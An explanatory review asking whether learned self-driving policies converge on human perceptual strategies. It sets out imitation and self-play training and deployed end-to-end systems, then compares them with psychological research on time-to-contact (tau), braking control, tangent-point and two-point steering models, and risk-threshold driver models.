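# Whether Learned Driving Policies Converge on Human-Like, Interpretable Strategies

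## Learned driving policies and the three questions asked of them

A driving policy is the function that turns a car's sensor readings and state, such as its speed, into steering and speed commands, or into a planned path that a simpler controller follows. Engineers used to write most of that function by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network (a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers) to do the job. They give the network examples or rewards, and an optimisation procedure changes the numbers until the network drives well. Because nobody writes down the resulting strategy, it is an open question whether the policy relies on the cues that people use or on a different method, and whether anyone who looked inside the network could tell.

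Inputs to learned driving policies vary widely. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, lidar (distance measurement by laser), radar, the car's own motion, detailed maps, route commands and written instructions. The output may be steering and throttle values, a series of points for the car to pass through, or a probability distribution over several possible paths.

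### From a chain of modules to one network

Traditionally, engineers divided the work of driving among separate programs. A perception module found the vehicles, people and lane markings around the car, a second module predicted where the road users would go, a third chose a path, and a controller steered the car along it. These modules are easy to test separately. If the car fails to slow for a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was in the list of objects that the perception module passed on. Problems arise in how the modules work together. A perception module may do well on detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and Guan and colleagues point out that the planner may work from a simplified or delayed summary that omits part of what the sensors picked up.

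An end-to-end model is a single network trained as a whole from sensor input to driving output, with no hand-designed stages between. During training, an error in the final steering can therefore alter every part of the network, including the layers that first process the image. The term has broadened, and Guan and colleagues also apply it to systems such as UniAD, which keeps recognisable parts for detection, mapping and prediction but organises them around the final plan. Engineers can still inspect those parts. In general, though, merging the stages removes the interfaces that once allowed module-by-module testing, as Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) observe in *Driving the Wrong Way*. They add that debugging turns into repeated rounds of new data and retraining, guided mainly by guesswork.

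### How a policy learns to drive

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded driving, usually by people. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, give a compact version. In simulation their network received a camera image of 200 by 88 pixels, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", and it produced two numbers, a steering angle and an acceleration. Training looked for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

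$$\sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big),$$

where $o_i$ is the observation at moment $i$, $c_i$ the command, $a_i$ the expert's action and $F$ the network. The error $\ell$ adds the squared mistake in steering to a weighted squared mistake in acceleration. The command is necessary because the same view of a junction can come before a left turn or a right one. Drift is a further difficulty: a good driver seldom strays, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of getting back into lane. Codevilla and colleagues therefore disturbed the steering during some of the recording and trained on the driver's corrections. Nothing in the sum refers to the driver's reasons. Any pattern in the input that predicts the expert's steering lowers the error, whether or not the expert relied on it.

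Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning that needs no recordings of human driving. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts in a simulator, receives numerical rewards for results such as reaching its destination and penalties for results such as a crash, and is adjusted to increase its total reward. In self-play, all the other road users are copies of the same policy, so the traffic drives badly at first and improves as the policy does. Guan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning of any kind as less dominant than imitation in end-to-end driving, and Motzkus and Bernhard still count the gap between simulated and real driving as a basic problem. Self-play matters more to the question of convergence than its share of the field would suggest, because a policy trained to copy people resembles them by design. If a policy trained without human examples brakes where people brake, either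 the task pushes both toward the same behavior or somebody wrote human preferences into the reward or the simulator, and it takes some checking to know which.

Many recent policies, whatever their training, propose several paths and score them. The reason is easiest to see with an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. Half of the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right, and a network that must give the single answer with the smallest average squared error will aim at the obstacle. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) adds that a single path leaves nothing to compare the chosen behaviour with. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, describe a small planner of the scoring type:

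- A vision network turns the front camera's image into a grid of numerical descriptions.
- The car's past motion and intended route set the starting value of one vector, which then gathers information from the image over four processing steps.
- From that vector the network produces a set of candidate sequences of speed and turning rate, and a simple motion model converts each into positions on the road.
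- A scoring component gives every path a cost, and the planner selects the cheapest.

Other designs, such as Hydra-MDP, score and rank a fixed set of paths. Motzkus and Bernhard describe scores that combine imitation of human drivers with progress along the route and penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable area and ignoring traffic lights. A policy of this type can therefore derive partly from human driving and partly from rules.

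### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives sensor data from a real drive and plans the next few seconds, and the testers measure how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took. The next sample comes from the recording regardless of what the policy planned. Gagvani and colleagues report an average error of 1.40 metres for their planner on such a test, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three others. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. After a slight steering error, for example, it has to make its next decision from a slightly wrong position.

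Open-loop tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues warn that they often fail to measure whether a policy avoids collisions, obeys the rules or recovers from its own mistakes. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* notes that a policy can score well just by extending the car's recent motion, so a low error does not prove that the policy used the camera. An intermediate kind of test lets the simulated car move freely while the other traffic replays a recording. Guan and colleagues call this non-reactive simulation and distinguish it from open-loop testing. However, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of the robotaxi company Waymo calls the replay of recorded data open-loop simulation, and compares it to stepping into a video in which the traffic does not react to you.

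### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "human-like and interpretable" combines three questions about a policy. Does it behave as people do? Does it use the same perceptual variables as people, meaning the quantities in the visual input that can guide action directly? Can a person understand how it works? A policy can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other two.

A car is 40 metres behind a slower one, and the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so they will collide in four seconds if neither changes speed. An automated car with a laser and a radar can measure the gap and the closing speed and divide one by the other. A human driver can't measure either directly, but can in principle get the same four seconds by dividing the size of the other car's image by the rate at which it grows (this ratio is called tau). If both begin to brake at four seconds, a recording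 of the two drives would show no difference, even though they used different quantities to time the braking. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to create conditions that affect one method but not the other. On an unlit road at night, for example, the laser measures distance as well as in daylight, but the driver sees little more than a pair of tail lights.

The opposite case, a controller that anyone can read and nobody would mistake for a person, takes one line of code. Let the front wheels turn back towards the lane centre by an angle proportional to the car's distance from it, $\delta = -ky$. For small angles, at a steady speed $v$ and with a distance $L$ between the axles, the offset $y$ then obeys

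$$\ddot{y} = -\frac{v^2 k}{L}\,y,$$

which is the equation of a frictionless pendulum. The wheels point straight ahead only at the instant when the car crosses the centre, and by then the car is travelling at an angle, so it overshoots, comes back and overshoots again. At 20 metres per second, with 2.7 metres between the axles and $k$ at a hundredth of a radian per metre, it weaves through a full cycle about every five seconds, indefinitely. A second term, for the direction in which the car is pointing, would damp the weaving. But the first version was already perfectly understandable, and that did nothing for its driving.

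Other combinations are also possible. A policy might track tau accurately but brake at two seconds where people brake at four. A network might match people in both its behaviour and its perceptual variables, yet spread the calculation over too many units for anyone to follow. Understanding also comes in degrees. An engineer may be able to predict what a policy will do without knowing why, or identify some of its internal features without knowing how they combine. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite internal activity as a few active features, can help identify these features. Some newer models give reasons for their decisions in words, but someone still has to check whether those reasons produced the decisions.

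A policy that resembles human driving is also not necessarily human-compatible, meaning able to share the road safely with people. For example, people tailgate, and a policy that copied them faithfully would tailgate too.

The three questions need different evidence. Road records and simulator runs provide evidence about behaviour. To study perceptual variables, researchers have to alter the input and watch what changes, or examine the network's internal activity. The evidence on perceptual variables in full-scale driving policies is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether such a policy relies on time to contact or on the tangent point (the point where the driver's line of sight just touches the inside edge of a bend).

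### End-to-end models on public roads

Tesla and Wayve are the clearest examples of companies that have put end-to-end models on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a driver to monitor it. According to the company's notes for version 12, reproduced in Tesla North's *2024.15.15 Release Notes* (2024), a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. End-to-end highway driving followed at the end of September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises a later description of the design by Ashok Elluswamy, the vice president in charge of the software. The network takes input from several cameras, navigation maps and data on the car's own motion, and training adjusts it "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Elluswamy also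 argued that training on human data gives the cars values in line with human ones, but this is a claim about behaviour and could be true even if the network represents the road quite differently from a person.

Version 15 reached its first customers on November 21, 2026. In release notes quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, Tesla announces upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". The main change is a new vision encoder, the part that first interprets the camera images. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis and humanoid robot. The company credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that it has not given the starting figure.

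Wayve, a London start-up, launched a public robotaxi service in its home city with Uber on September 3, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* puts the authorised fleet at 15 cars, each with a trained operator who can take over. Wayve (2026) describes its technology as based on end-to-end AI, which the Reuters reporter Norihiko Shirouzu contrasts with the more traditional mixture of AI, hand-written code and high-definition maps. The prototype that Tech Brew (2025) rode in had six cameras and one forward radar. Lambert's (2026) *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* reports that the carmaker has also signed an agreement to build the system into production cars within two years.

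*E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026) describes further designs presented at a Japanese industry summit in September 2026. The Japanese company Turing is testing a minivan with seven cameras and an accelerometer, in which a single model handles everything from camera video to path prediction and control. Turing showed video of a drive in Tokyo without human intervention and of tests on snow in Nagano. Nvidia presented a more cautious design for its Alpamayo models, in which a conventional driving system and a learned reasoning model each generate a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and picks one. Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said at the summit that most development now uses hybrids, with rules for the safety limits and an end-to-end model for judging the situation.

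Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, is closer to the hybrids. Thirumalai writes that the company has merged its many specialised modules into fewer, larger models but rejects a "single, black box". A separate onboard system checks every path that the main one proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps alongside its cameras. Lidar measures distance and radar measures speed, so a Waymo car can calculate time to contact by dividing distance by speed, whereas a Tesla has to work out both from images, much as a driver does. If any deployed network has learned the perceptual variables that humans use, it is more likely to be in a system that depends mainly on cameras. In these accounts, none of the companies says which visual quantities its network computes.

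## What human drivers respond to

People are poor judges of distance. Wann (2024) points out in a review, *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, that comparing the views of the two eyes helps little beyond about 10 metres and that pictorial cues to distance are unreliable. Participants in a simulator study, *Measuring drivers' visual information needs during braking*, underestimated distances by 70%. Yet drivers routinely stop behind one another without colliding. Psychologists have therefore looked for quantities in the image that could guide a driver who has no good estimate of distance. Much of this work follows James Gibson, who argued in the 1950s that the changing pattern of light at a moving eye can control movement directly, without an internal model of the scene.

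### Time to contact in a growing image

A car of width $S$ at a distance $Z$ fills a visual angle of roughly $\theta = S/Z$, measured in radians. If the gap closes at a speed $v$, the angle grows at the rate $\dot\theta = Sv/Z^2$. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{S/Z}{Sv/Z^2} = \frac{Z}{v}.$$

The width cancels, so the size of the car ahead makes no difference. This holds only while the speed is constant and the approach is head-on.

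The same division works for a camera, even an uncalibrated one, but the image size must be measured very precisely. In *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface*, Horn, Fang and Masaki consider an object 100 pixels wide and 100 video frames from contact. Its image grows by one pixel per frame, so estimating time to contact to within 10% requires measuring its size to within a tenth of a pixel. They instead used changes in brightness over the whole image, and tested the method on video from a car in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The driver seemed at first to brake in a way that kept time to contact roughly constant, and then came to a halt. The video covers only one driver on one stretch of road, and there was no independent measurement of the true distances.

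### Lee's braking rule

Once the driver brakes, the speed is no longer constant and tau understates the time left. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee proposed that drivers could control their braking by watching how fast tau itself changes, a quantity known as tau-dot. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed falls at the rate $d$, the deceleration, so differentiating $Z/v$ gives

$$\dot\tau = -1 + \frac{Zd}{v^2}.$$

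With no braking, tau-dot is $-1$, because every second that passes takes a second off the time to contact. The steady deceleration that stops a car exactly at an obstacle is $v^2/2Z$, and putting that into the equation gives a tau-dot of $-0.5$, which stays constant until the car stops. Lee's rule follows from this: the driver needs to brake harder if tau is falling faster than half a second per second, and can ease off if it is falling more slowly.

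Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from a stationary lorry. Tau is 2 seconds, and the driver needs a deceleration of 5 m/s² to stop at the lorry's bumper. After one second at that rate, the car is doing 15 metres per second with 22.5 metres to go, so tau has fallen by half a second to 1.5 seconds. If the driver instead brakes at a constant 4 m/s², tau-dot starts at $-0.6$ and the car hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second. To hold tau-dot at $-0.6$, the driver must brake harder as the gap closes. The required deceleration reaches 8 m/s², about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, with 1.25 metres left and the car still moving at 5 metres per second. If the car can brake no harder than that, it hits the lorry at a little over 2 metres per second. Values between $-0.5$ and zero are safe, because the hard braking comes early and then tapers.

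### Do drivers follow it?

Yilmaz and Warren (1995), in *Visual Control of Braking*, gave participants a brake that controlled a display of an approaching object. On some trials the object stood on a chequerboard ground, which gives information about speed, distance and size. On others there was no background, leaving only the object's expansion. Tau-dot averaged $-0.51$ during braking. Yilmaz and Warren also used the moments when participants adjusted the brake to estimate the tau-dot value at which participants switched between pressing harder and easing off, and got $-0.44$ and $-0.52$. Neither the ground nor the size of the object had an overall effect.

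The average on its own proves less than it seems to. Write $d^*$ for the ideal deceleration, $v^2/2Z$, and the equation for tau-dot becomes

$$\dot\tau = -1 + \frac{d}{2d^*}.$$

A driver who perceived distance and speed, worked out $d^*$ and braked at exactly that rate would also produce a tau-dot of $-0.5$, so the two theories predict the same stop. The second result favoured Lee's account, because removing the ground made no difference, and a driver who relied on distance and speed should have braked worse without it.

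That result has not held up well. A later series of braking simulations found behaviour broadly compatible with Lee's rule, but performance got worse without a ground plane and did not improve in conditions that ought to have made tau easier to estimate. Rock, Greville-Harris and Yates then tested tau-dot on real roads in *A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control*, comparing it with direct estimation and control of the ideal deceleration. Drivers in instrumented cars had to stop as close as possible to a visual target from various speeds and times to contact. The study found little support for tau-dot.

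Measurement error is also a practical reason to doubt it. Tau already contains a rate of change, so tau-dot depends on how that rate is itself changing, which magnifies small errors. In *Visual Navigation Using Sparse Optical Flow and Time-to-Transit*, Boretti, Bich and colleagues (2021) steered a wheeled robot by a quantity closely related to tau. They chose a control rule that avoided the derivative of that quantity because it was too noisy to use. Human vision may do better than their software, but taking the derivative would magnify its errors too.

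However, drivers need some sense of distance to estimate the ideal deceleration, and there is also good evidence that they lack one. In *Measuring drivers' visual information needs during braking*, the screen went blank at the start of half the trials, and drivers had to stop at a marked position from memory. When the target was six seconds away or more, they stopped too early and at scattered positions, as one would expect if they underestimated distance. They corrected these errors when the screen stayed on. So drivers clearly use continuing visual feedback to stop accurately, and tau-dot is one candidate for that feedback. The road tests suggest it is not the only one, and perhaps that drivers use whatever information the scene provides, which in a bare display is little except expansion.

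### Looming thresholds and small vehicles

A driver can use tau only if the image grows fast enough to see. Wann gives the example of a driver in a queue of traffic who has left the handbrake off. The driver knows the make and colour of the car in front but doesn't notice rolling towards it, because the looming is below the threshold of human vision.

If $\gamma$ is the slowest expansion a person can detect, setting $Sv/Z^2$ equal to $\gamma$ gives the time to contact at which an approaching object first visibly looms:

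$$\tau_{\text{threshold}} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{v\gamma}}.$$

Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, the documentation for a simulated driver, uses this formula as an upper bound on the time to contact that the driver can perceive. The driver treats anything longer as practically infinite. Unlike tau, this bound depends on the object's width. For illustration, the table assumes a threshold of 0.003 radians (about a sixth of a degree) per second.

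| Closing speed | Car, 1.8 m wide | Motorcycle, 0.8 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7.7 s before contact (77 m) | 5.2 s (52 m) |
| 20 m/s | 5.5 s (110 m) | 3.7 s (73 m) |
| 30 m/s | 4.5 s (134 m) | 3.0 s (89 m) |

The faster the approach, the less time remains when the looming becomes visible. In *Theory of visual information available for vehicle control*, Lee (1972) had already inferred that when one car follows another, the danger of a collision rises with the driver's detection threshold, the closing speed, and how hard the leading vehicle brakes. Lee concluded that drivers need a signal that tells them when to brake.

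On a simpler account, drivers might start to brake when the image expands at some critical rate, or when a weighted sum of its size and expansion rate passes a limit, without computing a ratio. *Using Perceptual Boundaries to Control Braking Actions* (2004) tested the weighted sum. Participants in a simple simulator drove from a standstill towards a stationary obstacle and stopped at a comfortable distance from it. The moments when they released the accelerator and first touched the brake matched a constant ratio of the image's angular size to its expansion rate, which is tau. This is some direct evidence that drivers use tau to decide when to start braking, though it comes from a very simple task. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a driver could rely on tau but only once the expansion is visible.

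Judgements about small vehicles are harder to explain with tau. People tend to judge that a small approaching object will arrive later than a large one, even when the two would arrive together. This size-arrival effect matters most to motorcyclists, because a driver waiting to turn across traffic may think there is time to go. Anyone relying on tau alone should not make this error, because the object's width cancels out. The threshold may explain the effect at long range, since the table shows that at 20 metres per second a driver has almost two seconds less to see a motorcycle loom than a car. People may also judge urgency partly from the image's size or its rate of expansion, without dividing one by the other. A motorcycle at 50 metres expands as fast as a car at 75 metres with the same closing speed, so at any range it would seem less urgent than a car at the same distance. Showing people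 vehicles whose images expand much faster than the threshold would separate the two explanations, because only the second predicts that the bias would remain.

The bias can also help show which cues a learned policy uses. A policy that divides laser-measured distance by closing speed should not estimate a later arrival for a motorcycle than for a car at the same distance and closing speed. A camera-based policy, or a small network trained to detect collisions, might well do so if it had learned to use expansion rate as a shortcut.

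### Optic flow and the moving eye

Optic flow, the streaming of the whole image as the observer moves, is the oldest candidate for what drivers use to steer. On a straight path, everything appears to stream outward from a single point in the direction of travel, called the focus of expansion. A driver could steer by keeping that point on the place they want to reach. The flow also contains information about time. The equations of Horn and colleagues imply that, under straight motion, each image point moves away from the focus at a speed equal to its distance from the focus divided by its time to contact. If a lamp post appears 10 degrees from the focus and drifts outward at 2 degrees per second, the car will draw level with it in about five seconds.

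This works for a camera fixed to the car, but drivers move their eyes. When a driver tracks a patch of road, the image of that patch stays still on the retina and the rest of the flow curves around it, even if the car is going perfectly straight. The still point then marks where the driver is looking and does not directly show where the car is heading. Wann reviews evidence that people can still recover their path from the distorted pattern, and that they also use the direction of a target relative to the body or the car, which they get from the angle of the head and eyes. Wann still calls flow the predominant source of information for steering, but concludes that Gibson's version is not enough for fast driving on winding roads.

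### The tangent point

Land and Lee (1994), in *Where we look when we steer*, recorded drivers' gaze and steering-wheel angle together on a winding road. The drivers looked for the tangent point of each bend one to two seconds before reaching the bend, and kept looking back to that point as they went round.

The geometry explains why it would be worth looking at. Treat the inside edge of the bend as an arc of radius $R$, with the car a distance $D$ outside it and travelling parallel to it. The line of sight to the tangent point meets the arc's radius at a right angle, which makes a right-angled triangle with one side $R$ and a hypotenuse $R + D$. The angle between those two sides equals the angle $\theta$ between the car's heading and the line of sight, so $\cos\theta = R/(R+D)$. The curvature of the path the car has to follow is then

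$$\frac{1}{R+D} = \frac{1-\cos\theta}{D} \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2D}.$$

If a car is 2 metres from the inside edge of a bend and the tangent point is 10 degrees off its heading, the bend has a radius of about 130 metres. At 20 degrees, the radius is about 33 metres. The driver needs only this angle and a rough idea of the distance to the edge to know how far to turn the wheel.

Drivers may not do this calculation. Murray, Reid and Davison (1998), in *Steering without Representation using Active Fixation*, built a robot that kept its camera on the tangent point and turned its wheels in proportion to the camera's angle. It followed a winding white track across the laboratory floor without estimating curvature. They also fitted a straight line and a square law to part of Land and Lee's data, and the straight line fitted better overall. When they fitted left and right bends separately, the square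 law was marginally better for the direction with more scatter, and the straight line was clearly better for the other. They stress that the robot's success does not establish which rule people use. It does show that a driver could get round a bend with a simpler rule than the formula.

Kandil, Rotter and Lappe (2009) compared steering by the tangent point with a flow-based method, in which the driver fixates points on the intended path and judges from how the flow curves whether the car is turning too much or too little. Nine people drove repeatedly round the four loops of a motorway junction. They looked at the tangent point when given no instructions. In the second half of the trials, the experimenters told them which method to use, and they drove more smoothly with the tangent point.

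### Tangent point or future path

Near a bend, the tangent point lies in almost the same direction as the path the driver intends to take. The rival theory holds that drivers look at this future path, which *Eye-movements in Real Curve Driving* (Lappi and Lehtonen, 2013) defines as the points on the road surface the driver wishes to pass through. Most studies had counted any glance within a few degrees of the tangent point as a glance at it, without measuring how close the future path was.

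Lappi, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *Beyond the tangent point*, measured gaze near both the tangent point and other candidate targets. Ten people drove an instrumented car along five kilometres of narrow Finnish road, four times in each direction. The researchers analysed the entries to 21 bends for the seven drivers whose data survived a power failure. When they counted gaze within 3 degrees of the tangent point, which is the usual method, they reproduced the usual result. But in right-hand bends 85% of that gaze was also within 3 degrees of another candidate target, as was 94% in left-hand bends, where the tangent point is on the centre line.

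The researchers tried assigning each measurement to the nearest target instead. The share assigned to the tangent point in right-hand bends ranged from 3% for one driver to 59% for another. They also checked whether gaze changed when more of the road beyond the bend was visible, which it shouldn't if people look at the tangent point. In right-hand bends, all seven drivers looked higher as the visible road extended upward, a result that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. In left-hand bends, six of the seven did, which was too few for statistical significance. The researchers conclude that neither theory has an overwhelming advantage. This seems right, because the eye-tracking is too noisy and the targets are too close together for percentages of gaze to decide between the theories.

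Even a perfect record of where a driver looks would not show how the driver uses the information. In *Steering with the head*, Land and Tatler studied the racing driver Tomas Scheckter at full speed on the Mallory Park circuit. Scheckter looked close to the tangent points but mostly not at them, and the offset differed from bend to bend but was consistent across laps. The direction of his head predicted the car's rate of rotation about a second later, with a correlation of 0.94. His head also moved about 0.3 seconds too early for the tangent point to have been driving it. Land and Tatler think he was steering largely from memory of the track and using the tangent points to check his line. Scheckter was only one expert on a circuit he knew well, and they think the tangent points are the main guide on an unfamiliar road. A person can evidently change strategy with practice while still looking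 in much the same place, so a map of where a network attends may not reveal its method.

### Steering by two points

Looking far ahead is not enough to keep a car in the middle of its lane. In a 1995 simulator experiment, Michael Land and Julia Horwood showed drivers only thin strips of the road, each one degree high (discussed in Lappi and Mole, 2018, *Visuomotor Control, Eye Movements, and Steering*). With only a far strip, drivers steered smoothly but drifted out of position. With only a near strip, they stayed in position but steered jerkily. With both strips, they seemed to steer as well as when they could see the whole road. A later objection is that the display's slow refresh rate may have caused part of this pattern.

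Salvucci and Gray, in *A two-point visual control model of steering* (2004), turned the idea into an equation that uses only the visual directions of two points, a near one and a far one:

$$\dot\delta = k_f\,\dot\theta_f + k_n\,\dot\theta_n + k_I\,\theta_n.$$

Here $\delta$ is the steering angle, $\theta_f$ and $\theta_n$ are the directions of the far and near points relative to the car's heading, and the three $k$ values are constants. The first two terms turn the wheel when either point drifts sideways in the view. The third keeps turning it for as long as the near point is off to one side. On a steady course neither point drifts, so the wheel stays still only if $\theta_n$ is zero, which means the car is lined up with the near point. Without the third term, the driver could settle into a stable path half a metre from the kerb.

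The near and far points give different information because of perspective. On a straight road, if a car is a distance $y$ off-centre and pointing at an angle $\psi$ to the lane, a point on the centre line a distance $\ell$ ahead appears in the direction $-y/\ell - \psi$. The first term dominates when $\ell$ is small and shrinks as $\ell$ grows, so the near point mostly reflects the car's position and the far point depends almost entirely on its heading. *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering* (Neumann and Deml, 2011) tested the model's assumptions on 42 people in a simulator and put the near region about 8 metres ahead and the far region 0.9 seconds ahead. At 20 metres per second, a position error of half a metre shifts the near point by 3.6 degrees and the far point by only 1.6. The two-point model doesn't weave because the far point supplies the heading term that the one-line controller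 $\delta = -ky$ lacked.

The far point can be the tangent point, a spot on the future path or the car in front. The equation needs only a direction, so it avoids the dispute over where drivers look. It is also simple enough to implement. Zheng, Okamoto and Tsiotras (2019) used a version of it to steer a one-fifth-scale car in *Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicle Control using the Two-Point Visual Driver Control Model*.

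The two-point model doesn't fully explain how people steer. Okafuji and colleagues found signs that drivers use the flow across the whole scene, not just the road edges near two points. Lappi and Mole object that the model needs a continuous view of both points, while drivers constantly look away at mirrors, signs and passengers and still keep steering. Drivers also alternate between two kinds of glance. Guiding fixations land about two seconds ahead, which Lehtonen, Lappi and colleagues (2014) give as the typical preview for curves, and the hands follow about a second later. Look-ahead fixations go much further up the road, have no such link to steering, and serve no purpose in a two-point model. Lappi and Mole suggest that they help to plan a path through several waypoints, which would require the brain to predict where the car will be, using an internal model of the car and the road.

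Such a model may be limited, though, because even experienced drivers apparently do not know the whole movement of a lane change by heart. Guy Wallis and colleagues asked experienced drivers to change lanes in a simulator without any visual feedback. The drivers turned the wheel to leave their lane and then brought it back to the centre, but left out the opposite turn that straightens the car in the new lane. Brief glimpses of the road at the right moment were enough to restore the manoeuvre.

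### Keeping risk below a threshold

Tau, the tangent point and the two-point model each cover one kind of situation. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) tried to derive several kinds of driving from one principle. They took the principle from Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala's 1970s theory that drivers do nothing about risk until it feels too high.

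The model surrounds the car's predicted path with a field that represents the driver's uncertainty about where the car will be. At a distance $s$ along the path, the field's height is $p(s - vt)^2$, where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is a look-ahead time of 3.5 seconds and $p$ is a constant. The field is therefore highest at the car and falls to zero at the look-ahead distance, $vt$. It is bell-shaped from side to side and widens with distance and steering angle. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second extends the field from 35 to 70 metres ahead and makes it four times as high at the car. A map assigns each point a penalty: zero in the lane, 500 outside the lane boundaries and 2,500 for another car. The model multiplies the field by the penalty at each point and adds up the results to get the perceived risk.

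While the risk is below the driver's threshold, the model follows the road and approaches its preferred speed. If the risk rises above the threshold, the model searches for a steering angle that brings it back down, and slows if steering isn't enough. The model doesn't steer to keep to the exact centre of the lane, which makes it more like human drivers than the two-point model is.

To set the model's parameters, Kolekar and colleagues had one 25-year-old man drive a simulated track ten times at his normal pace and ten times at a faster one. They fitted the faster style mainly by raising the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200 and the preferred speed from 21.6 to 26 metres per second. They then compared the model with published studies of seven situations. The model slowed for tight curves and narrow lanes, cut corners, moved away from parked cars and kept a nearly constant time gap behind another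 vehicle, though the gap was longer than the average driver's. When overtaking, it pulled out at a longer time to contact if the slower car was moving faster, as drivers do on real roads.

The comparison is fairly lenient, since it checks only whether speeds and positions change in the right direction, and almost any sensible driver slows down when the lane narrows. But the overtaking result matters for learned policies, because the model produces a human-like pattern in time to contact from positions on a grid, without calculating tau or using visual angles.

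The model also fails to return properly to its own lane after overtaking, because an empty oncoming lane contains nothing to hit. At a junction, where a person slows down because other cars might come, the model would speed up because there is more road to drive on.

### Reading a street

Much of city driving involves anticipating what might happen, and Wann compares how people and machines do this. He describes automated cars as they were in about 2023, so his low opinion of their competence should be discounted somewhat, but his comparison of the information available to each still holds. A car's cameras are fixed in place, so eye movements don't distort its optic flow as they do a human driver's. The car can also read its speed, steering angle and rate of turn directly, whereas a human driver has to see the turn happening and adjust.

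In Wann's account, people also benefit from having one visual pathway that detects approaching objects and prepares a response, and another that recognises what they are. On the road, the two usually finish together. He describes a narrow London street with planting tubs on one side and a pedestrian pushing a buggy on the other. A ranging sensor detects both as low surfaces that jut into the path. A driver may pass close to the tubs but not the buggy, so detecting the surface is useful only if the driver also recognises the object in time. Drivers can also point their sharpest vision at whatever is unclear, several times a second, and Wann finds it hard to see how fixed cameras could match this. That argument is weaker than the rest, because a camera with fine resolution everywhere doesn't need to point, although the driving system must still pick out the relevant detail.

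One example is a cyclist who looks back over a shoulder. Signalling means taking a hand off the bars and perhaps off the front brake, so many riders look behind them before signalling. An experienced driver who sees the glance slows down to let the cyclist move across. A self-driving car could recognise the cyclist and measure the gap correctly but still overtake at that moment, as plenty of human drivers do.

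## Theory and small networks that test for convergence

People and driving policies face the same physics. A car at 20 metres per second needs the same distance to stop whether a person or a policy is braking, and both must steer the same curvature through a bend. If one quantity in the image is easy to extract and sufficient for the task, evolution, practice and training might all lead to its use. This is the main argument for expecting convergence, and tau is its best example.

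*Perceptual Control with Large Feature and Actuator Networks* (2019) shows that a vehicle can steer by tau using only two ideal light sensors, one on each side of the centre of view. Tau for a fixed landmark is longest when the vehicle points straight at the landmark, so the vehicle can home in by turning whichever way makes tau longer. Small networks can also learn to estimate tau if engineers train them to, as in *MobileNeTTT* (2026), but that leaves open whether a network would find tau without being taught.

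Biologists have found neurons that respond to approaching objects in monkeys, pigeons, frogs and insects, according to *Computation of Object Approach by a Biophysical Model* (2011). Some neurons in the pigeon's brain behave much like tau. Another function, eta, $\eta \propto \dot\theta\,e^{-\alpha\theta}$, multiplies the image's rate of growth by a factor that shrinks as the image gets larger. Eta peaks shortly before contact, always at the same visual angle, $2\arctan(1/\alpha)$, so an animal that jumped at the peak would jump later for a small object than for a large one. More than one variable can therefore solve the same problem. People seem to rely on tau alone only for fast interceptions, not for ordinary braking.

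### Catching a ball

Much of the theoretical work on convergence concerns how a baseball fielder runs to catch a high ball. In 1968 Chapman proposed that the fielder watches the ball's angle above the horizon and runs so that the tangent of the angle grows at a constant rate, $c$. Without air resistance, a ball that spends $T$ seconds in the air is at a height of $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$ after $t$ seconds, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The horizontal distance between fielder and ball is the height divided by the tangent:

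$$d = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)}{ct} = \frac{g(T-t)}{2c}.$$

This reaches zero exactly when the ball lands. The fielder doesn't need to know how far away the ball is, or where or when it will land. If the tangent starts to grow faster, the ball is going overhead and the fielder should back up. If the tangent's growth slows, the fielder should run in.

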